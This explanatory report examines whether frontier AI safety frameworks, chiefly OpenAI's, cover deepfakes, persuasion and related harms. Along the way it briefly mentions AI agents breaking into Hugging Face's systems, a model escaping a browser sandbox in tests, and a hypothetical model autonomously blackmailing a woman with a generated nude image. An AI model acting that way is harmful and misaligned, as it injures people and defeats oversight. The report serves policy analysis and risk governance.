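# Frontier AI risk tiers and synthetic media: whether safety frameworks cover deepfakes

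## What a frontier risk tier is, and which harms synthetic media causes

A frontier safety framework is a document that lists the severe risks an AI developer tests its most capable models for, and what the developer will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. These frameworks sort risks into categories, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, and divide each category into risk tiers. A risk tier is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer must put particular safeguards in place. Synthetic media is images, video or audio that an AI model has made or altered. Developers mostly govern it outside these frameworks, through content policies, which are rules on what a product may generate. They enforce these rules with refusals and filters.

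Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", a person with only a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The framework has no comparable threshold for a model that makes a convincing video of a real person doing something she never did. It sets thresholds and required safeguards for three risk areas, called tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of them is about deepfakes, which are synthetic media that convincingly but falsely show a real person, place or event. Whether this is a gap or a sensible division of labour depends on what tiers are for and what kind of harm deepfakes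 do.

### How a tier works

OpenAI's cybersecurity category is the fullest worked example, because the company applied both of its levels, High and Critical, within seven months of 2026.

The procedure starts from a threat scenario. OpenAI's framework applies only to risks that could cause "severe" harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI calls this minimum its severity threshold. For cyber, it then worked out who might do damage on that scale, and how. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the tests and safeguards for a coding model, describes sustained campaigns of espionage, coercion, disruption or large-scale financial damage by attackers with custom tools and the patience to adapt. OpenAI separates these from "conventional cyber abuse", which includes phishing, credential theft, basic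 malware and opportunistic ransomware. These common crimes fall outside the scenario because they are episodic and simple.

OpenAI derives capability thresholds from the scenario. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model can reach the much higher Critical threshold in two ways. With the right tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

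No test measures either definition directly, so OpenAI uses proxies. It looked at past incidents that had caused severe harm through the two High routes, found that each had demanded three skills, and matched a benchmark to each skill:

- professional hacking puzzles for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- a public set of web-application flaws, CVE-Bench, for consistency;
- a simulated network, the Cyber Range, for complete operations.

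GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the set mark on all three tests. It completed 12 of 15 Cyber Range scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor, and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the simulated networks lack the active defences of a hardened target. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested the model on harder multi-stage scenarios, and it solved none. OpenAI treated the model as High on February 5, 2026 as a precaution, because it could not rule the capability out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious and called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

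At the High tier, OpenAI requires security controls to protect the model, safeguards against misuse before outside users get access, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical tier, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The last step is the decision to release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, advises on which safeguards are needed and whether they suffice. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Outsiders may advise but have no vote.

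### What changed for users

Despite the High designation, logged-in users had access to GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber abilities by default, under automated monitoring. Those who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep that access, through a pilot scheme that OpenAI launched the same day and described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI also diverted some risky traffic to a less capable model. In July, it put all three models of its next family at the High level too, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

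On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, later called GPT-6 Astra, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Days later it offered defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the two levels of access in the programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the July family, without its system-level cyber guardrails. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced vulnerability research. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, not Critical, so loosening access to it did not necessarily conflict with holding back Astra. According to The Next Web, the framework governs capability, not who gets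 access.

On September 1 OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, based on more direct evidence than in February. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also chained flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. These are OpenAI's own tests, but they come much closer to the definition of Critical than a benchmark score does. OpenAI therefore planned to give the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue members later. Everyone else would get a version whose safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber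 tools* (2026).

A tier of this kind constrains the company that wrote it, but the company also interprets the tier and can amend it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks after agents of its other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that a revision of the framework was under way, but the September designation still rested on the 2025 definition of Critical.

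### Uplift, and what it is measured against

The biology threshold compares what two novices can do, one with the model and the other with unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021. The difference is uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. Developers set thresholds on uplift because making a model withhold help that an attacker can get from a search engine inconveniences honest users and barely slows the attacker.

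The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. First, AI must add to the existing risk. Second, the harm must be severe and large in scale, on the order of injury to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. Third, there must be a credible, even if unlikely, way for the harm to occur. Fourth, the harm must be able to happen suddenly or be irreversible, so that the developer may have no time to react. In June 2025 the Forum saw a consensus forming around three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Synthetic media was not among them, although the Forum expects the list to change with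 the evidence. By then OpenAI had moved persuasion, its closest category to synthetic media, out of its own framework.

How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. A developer can set the baseline at a fixed date, as Anthropic did with 2023 for its initial assessments, so that the standard stays the same as the technology changes. Or it can compare each new model with whatever is already available, as Meta did in 2025 by asking whether a model enables "net new" outcomes. OpenAI's framework applies a version of this second approach to safeguards. If a rival has released a comparable model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it confirms that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival.

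A fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when competitors ignore it. A moving baseline allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", where many models each add a little risk and the total keeps growing, though no single model crosses a threshold.

For synthetic media, the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline. A current image or voice generator lets an amateur do far more than the tools of 2021 did, but each new generator adds little to what anyone can already use, often for free. A developer who consistently compares each release with the tools already available may never find one that counts, even as fakes become cheaper and more convincing every year.

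### Four kinds of harm

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of the evidence. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it covers evidence published before December 2025. The harms it describes fall into four groups, and the quality of the evidence differs greatly between them.

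**Sexual images.** The best-documented harms are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material. NCII means sexual or nude images of a person, real or generated, that are made or shared without consent. The most useful figure comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, in which 2.2% of respondents, or roughly 350 people, said someone had generated such images of them. This self-reported figure may well be too low, because victims can only report images they have discovered. Two other widely cited figures are less useful. An estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic doesn't measure the number of victims, and the 15% of British adults who report having seen deepfake pornography are mostly viewers. The great majority of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude one, explicitly target women.

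Harm to children is less well documented. Schools have reported pupils using nudify apps on classmates, mostly girls. In 2023, researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image models, including Stable Diffusion. Nobody has a reliable figure for how common this material is, and Bengio and colleagues find little expert agreement on how much of it circulates in schools. There is still strong evidence that the harm is real and serious.

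**Fraud and impersonation.** Criminals clone a voice or a face to pose as an executive, a relative or an account holder. In documented cases, people have sent small sums to a supposed relative, and company executives have authorised transfers of millions. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fakes that combine video, audio and text seem easier to spot than fakes in text or audio alone.

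The evidence from individual cases is good, but there is no sound estimate of how much synthetic media has increased fraud overall. The OECD's incident monitor shows a steep rise since 2021 in reported events that involve generated content, but this count mixes fraud with sexual images, and it can grow with public attention as well as with crime. Victims also keep quiet out of embarrassment.

**Political deception** is the harm with the widest gap between what is possible and what researchers have observed. Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, and that AI companies' investigations of influence operations found little sign that people widely shared the output. The 1% figure leaves out fakes that nobody flagged or recognized as AI-generated. Still, Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect modest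 effects: distributing content often costs more than making it, and AI mainly lowers the cost of making it.

The laboratory results on persuasion are stronger, but they mostly concern text. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its message by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by people. This result is relevant to chatbots and generated articles, but it is poor evidence of how a fabricated video of a candidate affects an election.

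**Loss of trust in genuine evidence.** Once convincing fakes are common, a person caught on a real recording can claim it was generated, and a court or newsroom has to take the claim seriously. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a risk and report researchers' warnings of damage to court evidence and public trust in information. They give no measure of how far this has gone, but they present evidence for one precondition, that people are bad at telling real from fake. In several studies, participants did no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. Warning labels on generated videos raised the share that viewers recognised from 10.7% to only 21.6%.

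The main technical response to synthetic media is provenance data, which records that a file was made by AI. This can be signed metadata, a verifiable record of origin that travels with the file, or an invisible watermark, a machine-readable signal inside the image, sound or video itself. Skilled users can remove watermarks or fool the detectors, and the method is weakest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Camera makers can also have their devices sign genuine recordings. Provenance data helps with deception, but it does little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a generated nude image of her, because the image harms her even if nobody believes it is real.

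### One catastrophe or many injuries

In the cyber threat scenario, a single attacker causes damage that a whole country would notice, in one event or at most one campaign. The documented harms of synthetic media mostly consist of a very large number of separate injuries, caused by different people using different tools, and each is too small to meet a severity threshold.

Added together, these harms are not small. If the 2.2% survey rate held in a country of 50 million adults, 1.1 million of them would know that someone had generated a sexual image of them. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people and does not require that it happen in one event. Someone who regards the worst cases of NCII as grave injury could therefore argue that the threshold has already been passed. The other conditions for a tier are a greater obstacle than the definition.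 The harm must be traceable to what a particular model adds, and it must be too sudden or too irreversible for an ordinary response. Whether NCII meets the second condition depends on whose position one takes, because a society has time to react as cases rise, but the person in the image usually has no way to withdraw it.

Developers treat other harms this way too. Phishing also harms many people one at a time, and OpenAI leaves it outside its frontier cyber scenario for much the same reason, handling it through ordinary abuse enforcement. A model able to run a major cyber campaign can usually write a phishing email, so the safeguards that the High tier requires may also catch some phishing. But an image generator with no dangerous skill in biology or cyber triggers no tier, so its only safeguards against deepfakes are those required by its developer's content policy and the law.

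## OpenAI's persuasion category, dropped in 2025 and partly restored in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion as a tracked category from December 2023 until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it. The category covered a model's ability to change what people believe or how they act, which is part of what synthetic media can do, and a high enough grade would have blocked a model's release. In May 2026, OpenAI listed a similar risk, harmful manipulation, in a separate document written to satisfy new laws, but set no risk levels for it.

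### Four levels of persuasion

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It described these as the smallest set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision, and expected the list to grow.

OpenAI set each persuasion level by comparing the model's output with something a human could produce, to judge what kind of human persuasion the model could make almost free. Strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes a skilled person a lot of time, for example in a face-to-face conversation with a voter. A model that matched that person could have the same conversation with millions of people.

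| Level | What the model's content can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper or a talk with a random stranger | It would be like hiring a huge, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
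| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a superhuman weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if the model scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. The same limit applied to persuasion and biological weapons.

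The category covered more than text. OpenAI gave a polished podcast as an example of strong persuasion and included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money, information or access. The category would therefore have covered some voice fraud. But every level measured how convincing the content was, not whether a voice or face could pass for that of a real person.

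In 2024 OpenAI applied the levels to GPT-4o, a model that could both write and speak, and reported the results in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It registered its thresholds in advance. For text, it measured how far the model's articles and chatbots moved people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared this with the effect of articles by professional writers. Overall the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated text as marginally Medium, the highest grade that still allowed release.

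To test voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races and measured shifts in their preferences between hypothetical parties. Participants either listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, and the voice was either GPT-4o's or a human's. The model's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. A week later, hardly any effect remained. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice Low.

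The tests show that a company can measure persuasion by experiment, against a threshold set in advance. They show much less about deepfakes, because the voice did not imitate anyone the listeners knew. OpenAI handled impersonation separately, by restricting the product to preset voices.

### Version 2 and its five criteria

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on April 15, 2025. It now tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework of Meta's:

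- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable chain of causes by which frontier AI could bring about severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the severity threshold, set at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or at economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody can currently produce the outcome with existing tools at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of this baseline.
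- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing models it judged to be high risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

Persuasion was no longer on the list. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the company would instead handle it through the Model Spec, which is its published account of how its models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also said that persuasion risks did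 not fit its criteria, citing the definition of severe harm, but it did not go through the criteria one by one.

As evidence of its societal work, OpenAI cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets a standard for signed provenance data, and its support for provenance bills in Florida and California. Provenance data is mostly used for images, audio and video, so OpenAI evidently saw synthetic media as part of the persuasion problem when it removed the category.

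Nuclear and radiological risks also lost their tracked status in 2025, but they became a Research Category, OpenAI's term for a capability that might contribute to severe harm but does not yet meet the five criteria. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for such capabilities, improving ways to measure them and publishing summaries where feasible. Persuasion did not become a Research Category. Social engineering remained only within another Research Category, long-range autonomy, as something a model might do during a cyberattack that no human was directing.

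### Harmful manipulation in the 2026 document

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document to explain how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Persuasion returned under a different name to the list that OpenAI keeps for regulators, but not to the tracked categories, because the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach.

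OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes the last of these as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. It does not mention images, video or voice. A fake video of a candidate spread by an organised campaign would clearly fit the description. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to persuade a single employee to make a bank transfer also distorts behaviour, but this does not resemble the examples. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) does not fit the description.

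The tests and levels differ more. For cyber offence, OpenAI sets out three tiers, each with a description and examples. The upper two are close to the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. The biological and chemical tiers follow the same pattern, with the same comparison between a novice using the model and a novice using the tools of 2021. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset thresholds and can add expert testing if the results warrant it. If too much risk remains after safeguards, it does not release the model.

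OpenAI gives harmful manipulation one short paragraph in this part of the document. It calls its approach "exploratory", warns that it may change substantially, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI refers to "this risk tier", but the paragraph contains no tier, only a statement that more research will follow. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but is still in the early stages of working out how to do so for manipulation. No manipulation test result would automatically trigger a safeguard or delay a release.

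The document gives outsiders a better record than a usage policy would. OpenAI promises to reassess it at least once a year and to publish the reasons for material changes within 30 days. If OpenAI later sets levels for manipulation, or gives up on doing so, outsiders should be able to see the change.

The loss-of-control category includes a model acting autonomously in ways that would count as extortion or theft if a human did them. It would therefore cover a model that autonomously blackmailed a woman with a generated nude image, but a man who used the same model to blackmail her would fall outside all four categories.

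### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

The Preparedness Framework may soon change again. OpenAI decided to rewrite it because, as Constantin reported, most of the document dates to December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building.

OpenAI's announcement of the decision, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave two reasons for concern, the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Persuasion played no part in the decision. The most concrete change was closer monitoring of models in training and use, which adds about 20% to the computing power required. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for the safety evidence it thinks developers should produce before continuing a frontier training run.

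OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by mid-November. On November 10, the newest entries on its *Safety* news page were about a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and a community safety report. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on November 18, covered containing, monitoring and aligning models from training to release. For now, OpenAI decides what to track using its April 2025 criteria.

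OpenAI revised the Model Spec, one of the places to which it had moved persuasion. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the October 29 version is organised around five values, including human agency, or helping users make their own decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The Model Spec describes how models should behave, and OpenAI can still sell a model that falls short of it, whereas under the 2023 framework a High score for persuasion would have kept the model off the market.

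### How far persuasion and deepfakes overlap

Even if OpenAI had kept the persuasion category, it would have covered only some of the harm that deepfakes do. The overlap is clearest in politics, where someone might fake a video of a candidate to change how people vote. But most of what the category measured did not involve faking people, since a chatbot that argues well can change a voter's mind in plain text.

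Voice fraud partly fits the persuasion category. The fraudster wants the victim to act, and OpenAI included social engineering in its 2023 version. But a cloned voice deceives the victim about who is speaking, and a father who believes his daughter is asking for bail money does not need much persuading. A voice model that could imitate her perfectly might still score Low on a test like the one for GPT-4o, which measured shifts in political preference.

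The persuasion category does not cover NCII, because the image harms its victim without persuading anyone. An image model could be useless for propaganda and still be used to cause great harm of this kind. A framework would need a category based on injury to the person shown to cover NCII.

### Testing NCII and voice fraud against the five criteria

If persuasion is the wrong category for these harms, OpenAI could in principle create another, which would have to meet the five criteria.

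**Plausible.** A criminal can clone a voice and use it to defraud a victim, but severe harm is less certain because thousands of large frauds would have to succeed. That becomes easier to imagine as models get better at choosing targets, placing calls and holding conversations without human help. Making and sharing NCII injures the victim directly, so severe harm requires only enough victims, provided that "grave injury" includes psychological injury. It is unclear from OpenAI's definition whether it does.

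A model's ability to produce NCII is surprisingly easy to measure. Testers could switch off the model's safeguards, give it photographs of consenting adults and check whether it produces realistic nude images of them. This capability is much closer to the harm than answering biology questions is to building a weapon. But most good image models could probably do this, so the test would show that developers need safeguards without separating one tier from the next. For voice fraud, testers can measure how often listeners mistake a clone for the real speaker. But that rate is a poor guide to losses, which also depend on whom the criminals call, what they know about the victim and what the bank checks.

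OpenAI's threshold for "severe" harm, "hundreds of billions" of dollars, must mean at least $200 billion. That equals 8,000 frauds of $25 million, roughly what the engineering firm Arup lost after criminals used deepfakes to impersonate its staff, or about 22 such frauds a day for a year. If the average loss were $10,000, it would take 20 million frauds. OpenAI does not set a period for counting the damage, but there is no evidence that losses are anywhere near this level.

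The human half of the threshold is easier to reach. In the earlier example of a country with 50 million adults, 1.1 million know they are victims of generated sexual images. If only one in 200 of them suffered an injury grave enough to count, that would be 5,500 people. The one in 200 is illustrative, because no survey has established the real share. The total also covers harm from every tool in use, while a tier applies to the model a developer is about to release.

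The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold, but this does little to cover the documented harms of synthetic media as long as each injury counts as its own incident. OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and the losses must arise from a single incident. Forty frauds the size of Arup's would add up to $1 billion, but separate frauds would not count, whatever their total. A fake announcement that briefly crashed a stock market might count.

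OpenAI's **net new** criterion can be read in two ways. An outcome does not qualify if anyone can "currently" produce it with existing tools but without frontier AI. This would exclude NCII, because nudify apps are widely available and do not need the most advanced models. Measured against the tools of 2021, however, both harms could qualify, because the criterion covers entirely new outcomes and also changes in scale, cost and type of attacker, such as a schoolchild who can make a convincing fake nude in a minute.

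Of the five criteria, NCII most clearly meets "instantaneous or irremediable". A victim feels the harm as soon as she learns that the image is circulating, and she can rarely get every copy deleted. Fraud is also quick, but a bank may be able to recall the payment, and an insurer or employer can reimburse the loss. For both harms, though, the total that might meet the severity threshold builds up only over months or years.

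Severity and novelty are the main obstacles, and for NCII both depend on choices that OpenAI has left open. A company that added up separate injuries and compared its models with the tools available in 2021 could make a respectable case for tracking NCII. The case for tracking voice fraud would remain weak without much better figures on losses.

### Critics of the removal

Mowshowitz sharply criticized the 2025 change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He wrote that including persuasion had been a major strength of the first version, and that other companies' frameworks lacked it. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion require a response from society as a whole, but denied that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". He also cited OpenAI's old Critical level, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. If such a model is possible, it is hard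 to argue that persuasion can never cause severe harm.

His best objection is that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a Research Category. Doubts about measurement or the route to harm could justify taking persuasion off the tracked list, but Research Categories exist to resolve exactly those doubts. He also reported that a response from OpenAI's own o3 model described the company's reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended at least that status, though a chatbot's response is not much evidence either way.

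Other critics had different priorities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged version 2 "clearly better" overall than the old version, with a more sensible structure, but still underspecified and totally inadequate. Its main complaint was about the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

Andrew Maynard, an academic who writes on risk and innovation, gives a more general explanation in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), a preprint that he also published on his site Future of Being Human. He compared safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that four filters determine which risks tend to survive in a framework that a company writes for itself. Roughly, a risk is likely to drop out if the company cannot put a number on it (measurability),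 if the harm falls below the chosen threshold (severity), if nobody can readily check the work (auditability), or if managing it would put the company at a disadvantage (competitive cost). Maynard calls the risks that drop out "orphan risks", and persuasion is his opening example.

He complains that OpenAI's handling of persuasion became discretionary, with no published thresholds, no responses fixed in advance and no public record of how its thinking changed. He does not claim that the company stopped dealing with persuasion. He uses the term "safety differential" for the difference between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

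The history of OpenAI's persuasion category supports part of this argument. OpenAI publicly lists measurability and severity among its five criteria. The timing also fits, because OpenAI restored manipulation when the law required it, and Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown. But lack of measurability cannot be the whole explanation, since OpenAI ran persuasion experiments in 2024 and published the grades.

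Auditability and competitive disadvantage are harder to establish as motives, because OpenAI cites neither. A commercial motive is plausible, since a model uses similar skills to write a persuasive op-ed and a good cover letter, so safeguards against persuasion could easily make the product worse. But this is an inference, and OpenAI's stated reason, that persuasion falls short of severe harm, would also explain the decision.

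The 2026 document also shows the limits of legal pressure. Regulators got OpenAI to put manipulation on its list, but not yet to set a threshold or a test for it. The safety differential has narrowed more in OpenAI's written framework than in its procedures for deciding whether to release a model.

### The case for a narrow framework

OpenAI defends itself in two sentences of a footnote, saying that its wider safety work covers many harms below the severity threshold, and that it set that threshold high so that the gravest risks receive attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI could have made a stronger case for this position.

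Tracking a category takes a lot of work. OpenAI has to maintain a threat model, test every covered model and, once a model reaches High, document that the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group then has to review the results. If the list also included NCII, fraud, harassment and biased answers, the people who assess biological weapons risks would have less time for each decision. Companies might also become less willing to stop a release if every release triggered several warnings.

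Some expert opinion supports a short list. In a survey described in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts predicted that the most severe risks would be dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization. They considered ten areas of harm, including privacy, democratic norms and toxic content, so the survey covered the harms that synthetic media causes. It only partly supports OpenAI's list, however, because OpenAI does not track competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers to outpace one another.

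The safeguards attached to tiers also suit some dangers better than others. At the High level, OpenAI requires strict security for the model itself, because a stolen model that can help build a weapon is dangerous in the hands of even one buyer. The useful measures against NCII are refusing to undress people in photographs, blocking known victims' images, closing abusers' accounts and responding quickly to complaints. A content policy can require these measures for every image model from the first day, including weak ones, whereas a tier's safeguards apply only once a model crosses the threshold.

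OpenAI also argues that tests before release cannot reveal much about political influence operations and that monitoring afterwards works better. This is reasonable up to a point, because the success of propaganda depends heavily on who distributes it and to whom, which no laboratory test of the model can capture. But the success of a cyberattack also depends on the attacker and the target, and OpenAI uses both tests and monitoring for cyberattacks. A persuasion score would be incomplete, but the GPT-4o experiments show that it would still contain some information.

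On balance, the high threshold is easier to defend for private injuries such as NCII than for persuasion. Keeping NCII out of the tiers makes sense if the company has a strict content policy and enforces it, because refusals and takedowns help victims more than a risk rating would. But victims have no assurance that the policy will last, since the company can loosen it without explaining the change under the framework. Persuasion could affect a whole country at once, which is the kind of danger frameworks are meant to address. Even a narrow framework can include it as a Research Category, which would require OpenAI to keep working on a threat model and a way to measure the risk, without delaying releases.

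## ChatGPT Images, given biology safeguards by tier and deepfake safeguards by policy

ChatGPT Images is OpenAI's image generator, which people can use in ChatGPT and developers can build into their own products. OpenAI released versions 2.0 (April), 2.5 (September) and 2.6 (November) in 2026, each with a system card. The first two cards name more convincing deepfakes as a new danger, but OpenAI gave the generator tier-level safeguards only for biology and left deepfakes to its content policy. The cards also report how often enforcement of that policy fails on difficult test prompts, which helps show how well a policy works without tier-level safeguards.

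### More convincing fakes

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o. Its previous image generator, DALL·E 3, was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a picture. The new generator was autoregressive, meaning it produced an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model writes a sentence. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it could make photorealistic pictures, put text into them reliably, and transform images supplied by the user. The ability to transform images matters most for deepfakes, because a user with a photograph of someone no longer has to describe that person.

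OpenAI acknowledged in the addendum that the new abilities brought new risks. It focused on what it called marginal risks, meaning those beyond the risks it already knew from DALL·E and its video model, Sora. In automated attack tests, about 97% of outcomes were not unsafe by OpenAI's measure.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) addresses deepfakes more directly, warning that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing fakes of real people, places or events, including political and sexual ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) repeats the warning almost word for word. Version 2.5 also keeps more of the original picture when a user edits it. This is useful to a company editing pictures of its mascot, but it also keeps a real woman's face recognisable after someone changes her clothes or surroundings.

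According to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026), version 2.6 lets users turn an image into a GIF, a short silent animation, and have the generator retain a reference image for later requests. OpenAI's usage policies forbid the kinds of deepfakes its cards describe, but how much this protects people depends on the checks that enforce it.

### How OpenAI checks a request

OpenAI calls these checks its safety stack. For a request to version 2.5, they run in this order:

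1. A language model compares the request with the policy before anything reaches the image generator, and refuses if it finds a violation. In April, OpenAI used simpler text classifiers for this step.
2. A second model, the safety reasoning model, examines all the text and images that the user has supplied. If any of it violates the policy, generation stops.
3. The generator makes the picture.
4. The safety reasoning model examines the finished picture and blocks it if necessary, so that the user never sees it.

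The September card adds a check that analyzes uploaded images and prompts together to catch malicious edits. A holiday photograph and a request to change someone's clothing may each be harmless alone but harmful in combination. OpenAI also checks the finished image, which can catch a harmful result from a request that looked innocent.

Version 2.0 introduced a thinking mode, in which a reasoning model plans the picture first, can search the web, and can produce several images from one prompt. OpenAI trained this model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so a user who asks for a gory scene may get a milder picture even if no filter blocks the request.

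### Why an infographic earned biology safeguards

Images 2.0 could have been used to spread knowledge about biological weapons. It was much better than its predecessors at drawing dense text, and in thinking mode it could look up facts before it drew. An infographic with accurate labels and steps is a set of instructions, and a filter that checks only ChatGPT's written answers would miss it.

OpenAI tested the model with prompts designed to elicit pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and found that in limited cases they were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI set safeguards as if the model had reached the High threshold, meaningful help to a novice, but did not say that it had. The company took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer on the user's behalf, although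 it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice that much.

As a precaution, OpenAI wrote a biology policy specifically for images, which the safety reasoning model applies to every Images 2.0 input and output. OpenAI tested this on 772 images from the risk category. It reports that recall (the share of dangerous images the model catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) are comparable to those of its text systems, but gives neither figure. Measuring precision also requires harmless images, and OpenAI does not state in the card how many it used. Human reviewers and models with advanced biological knowledge later search for signs of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some accounts when it finds a pattern.

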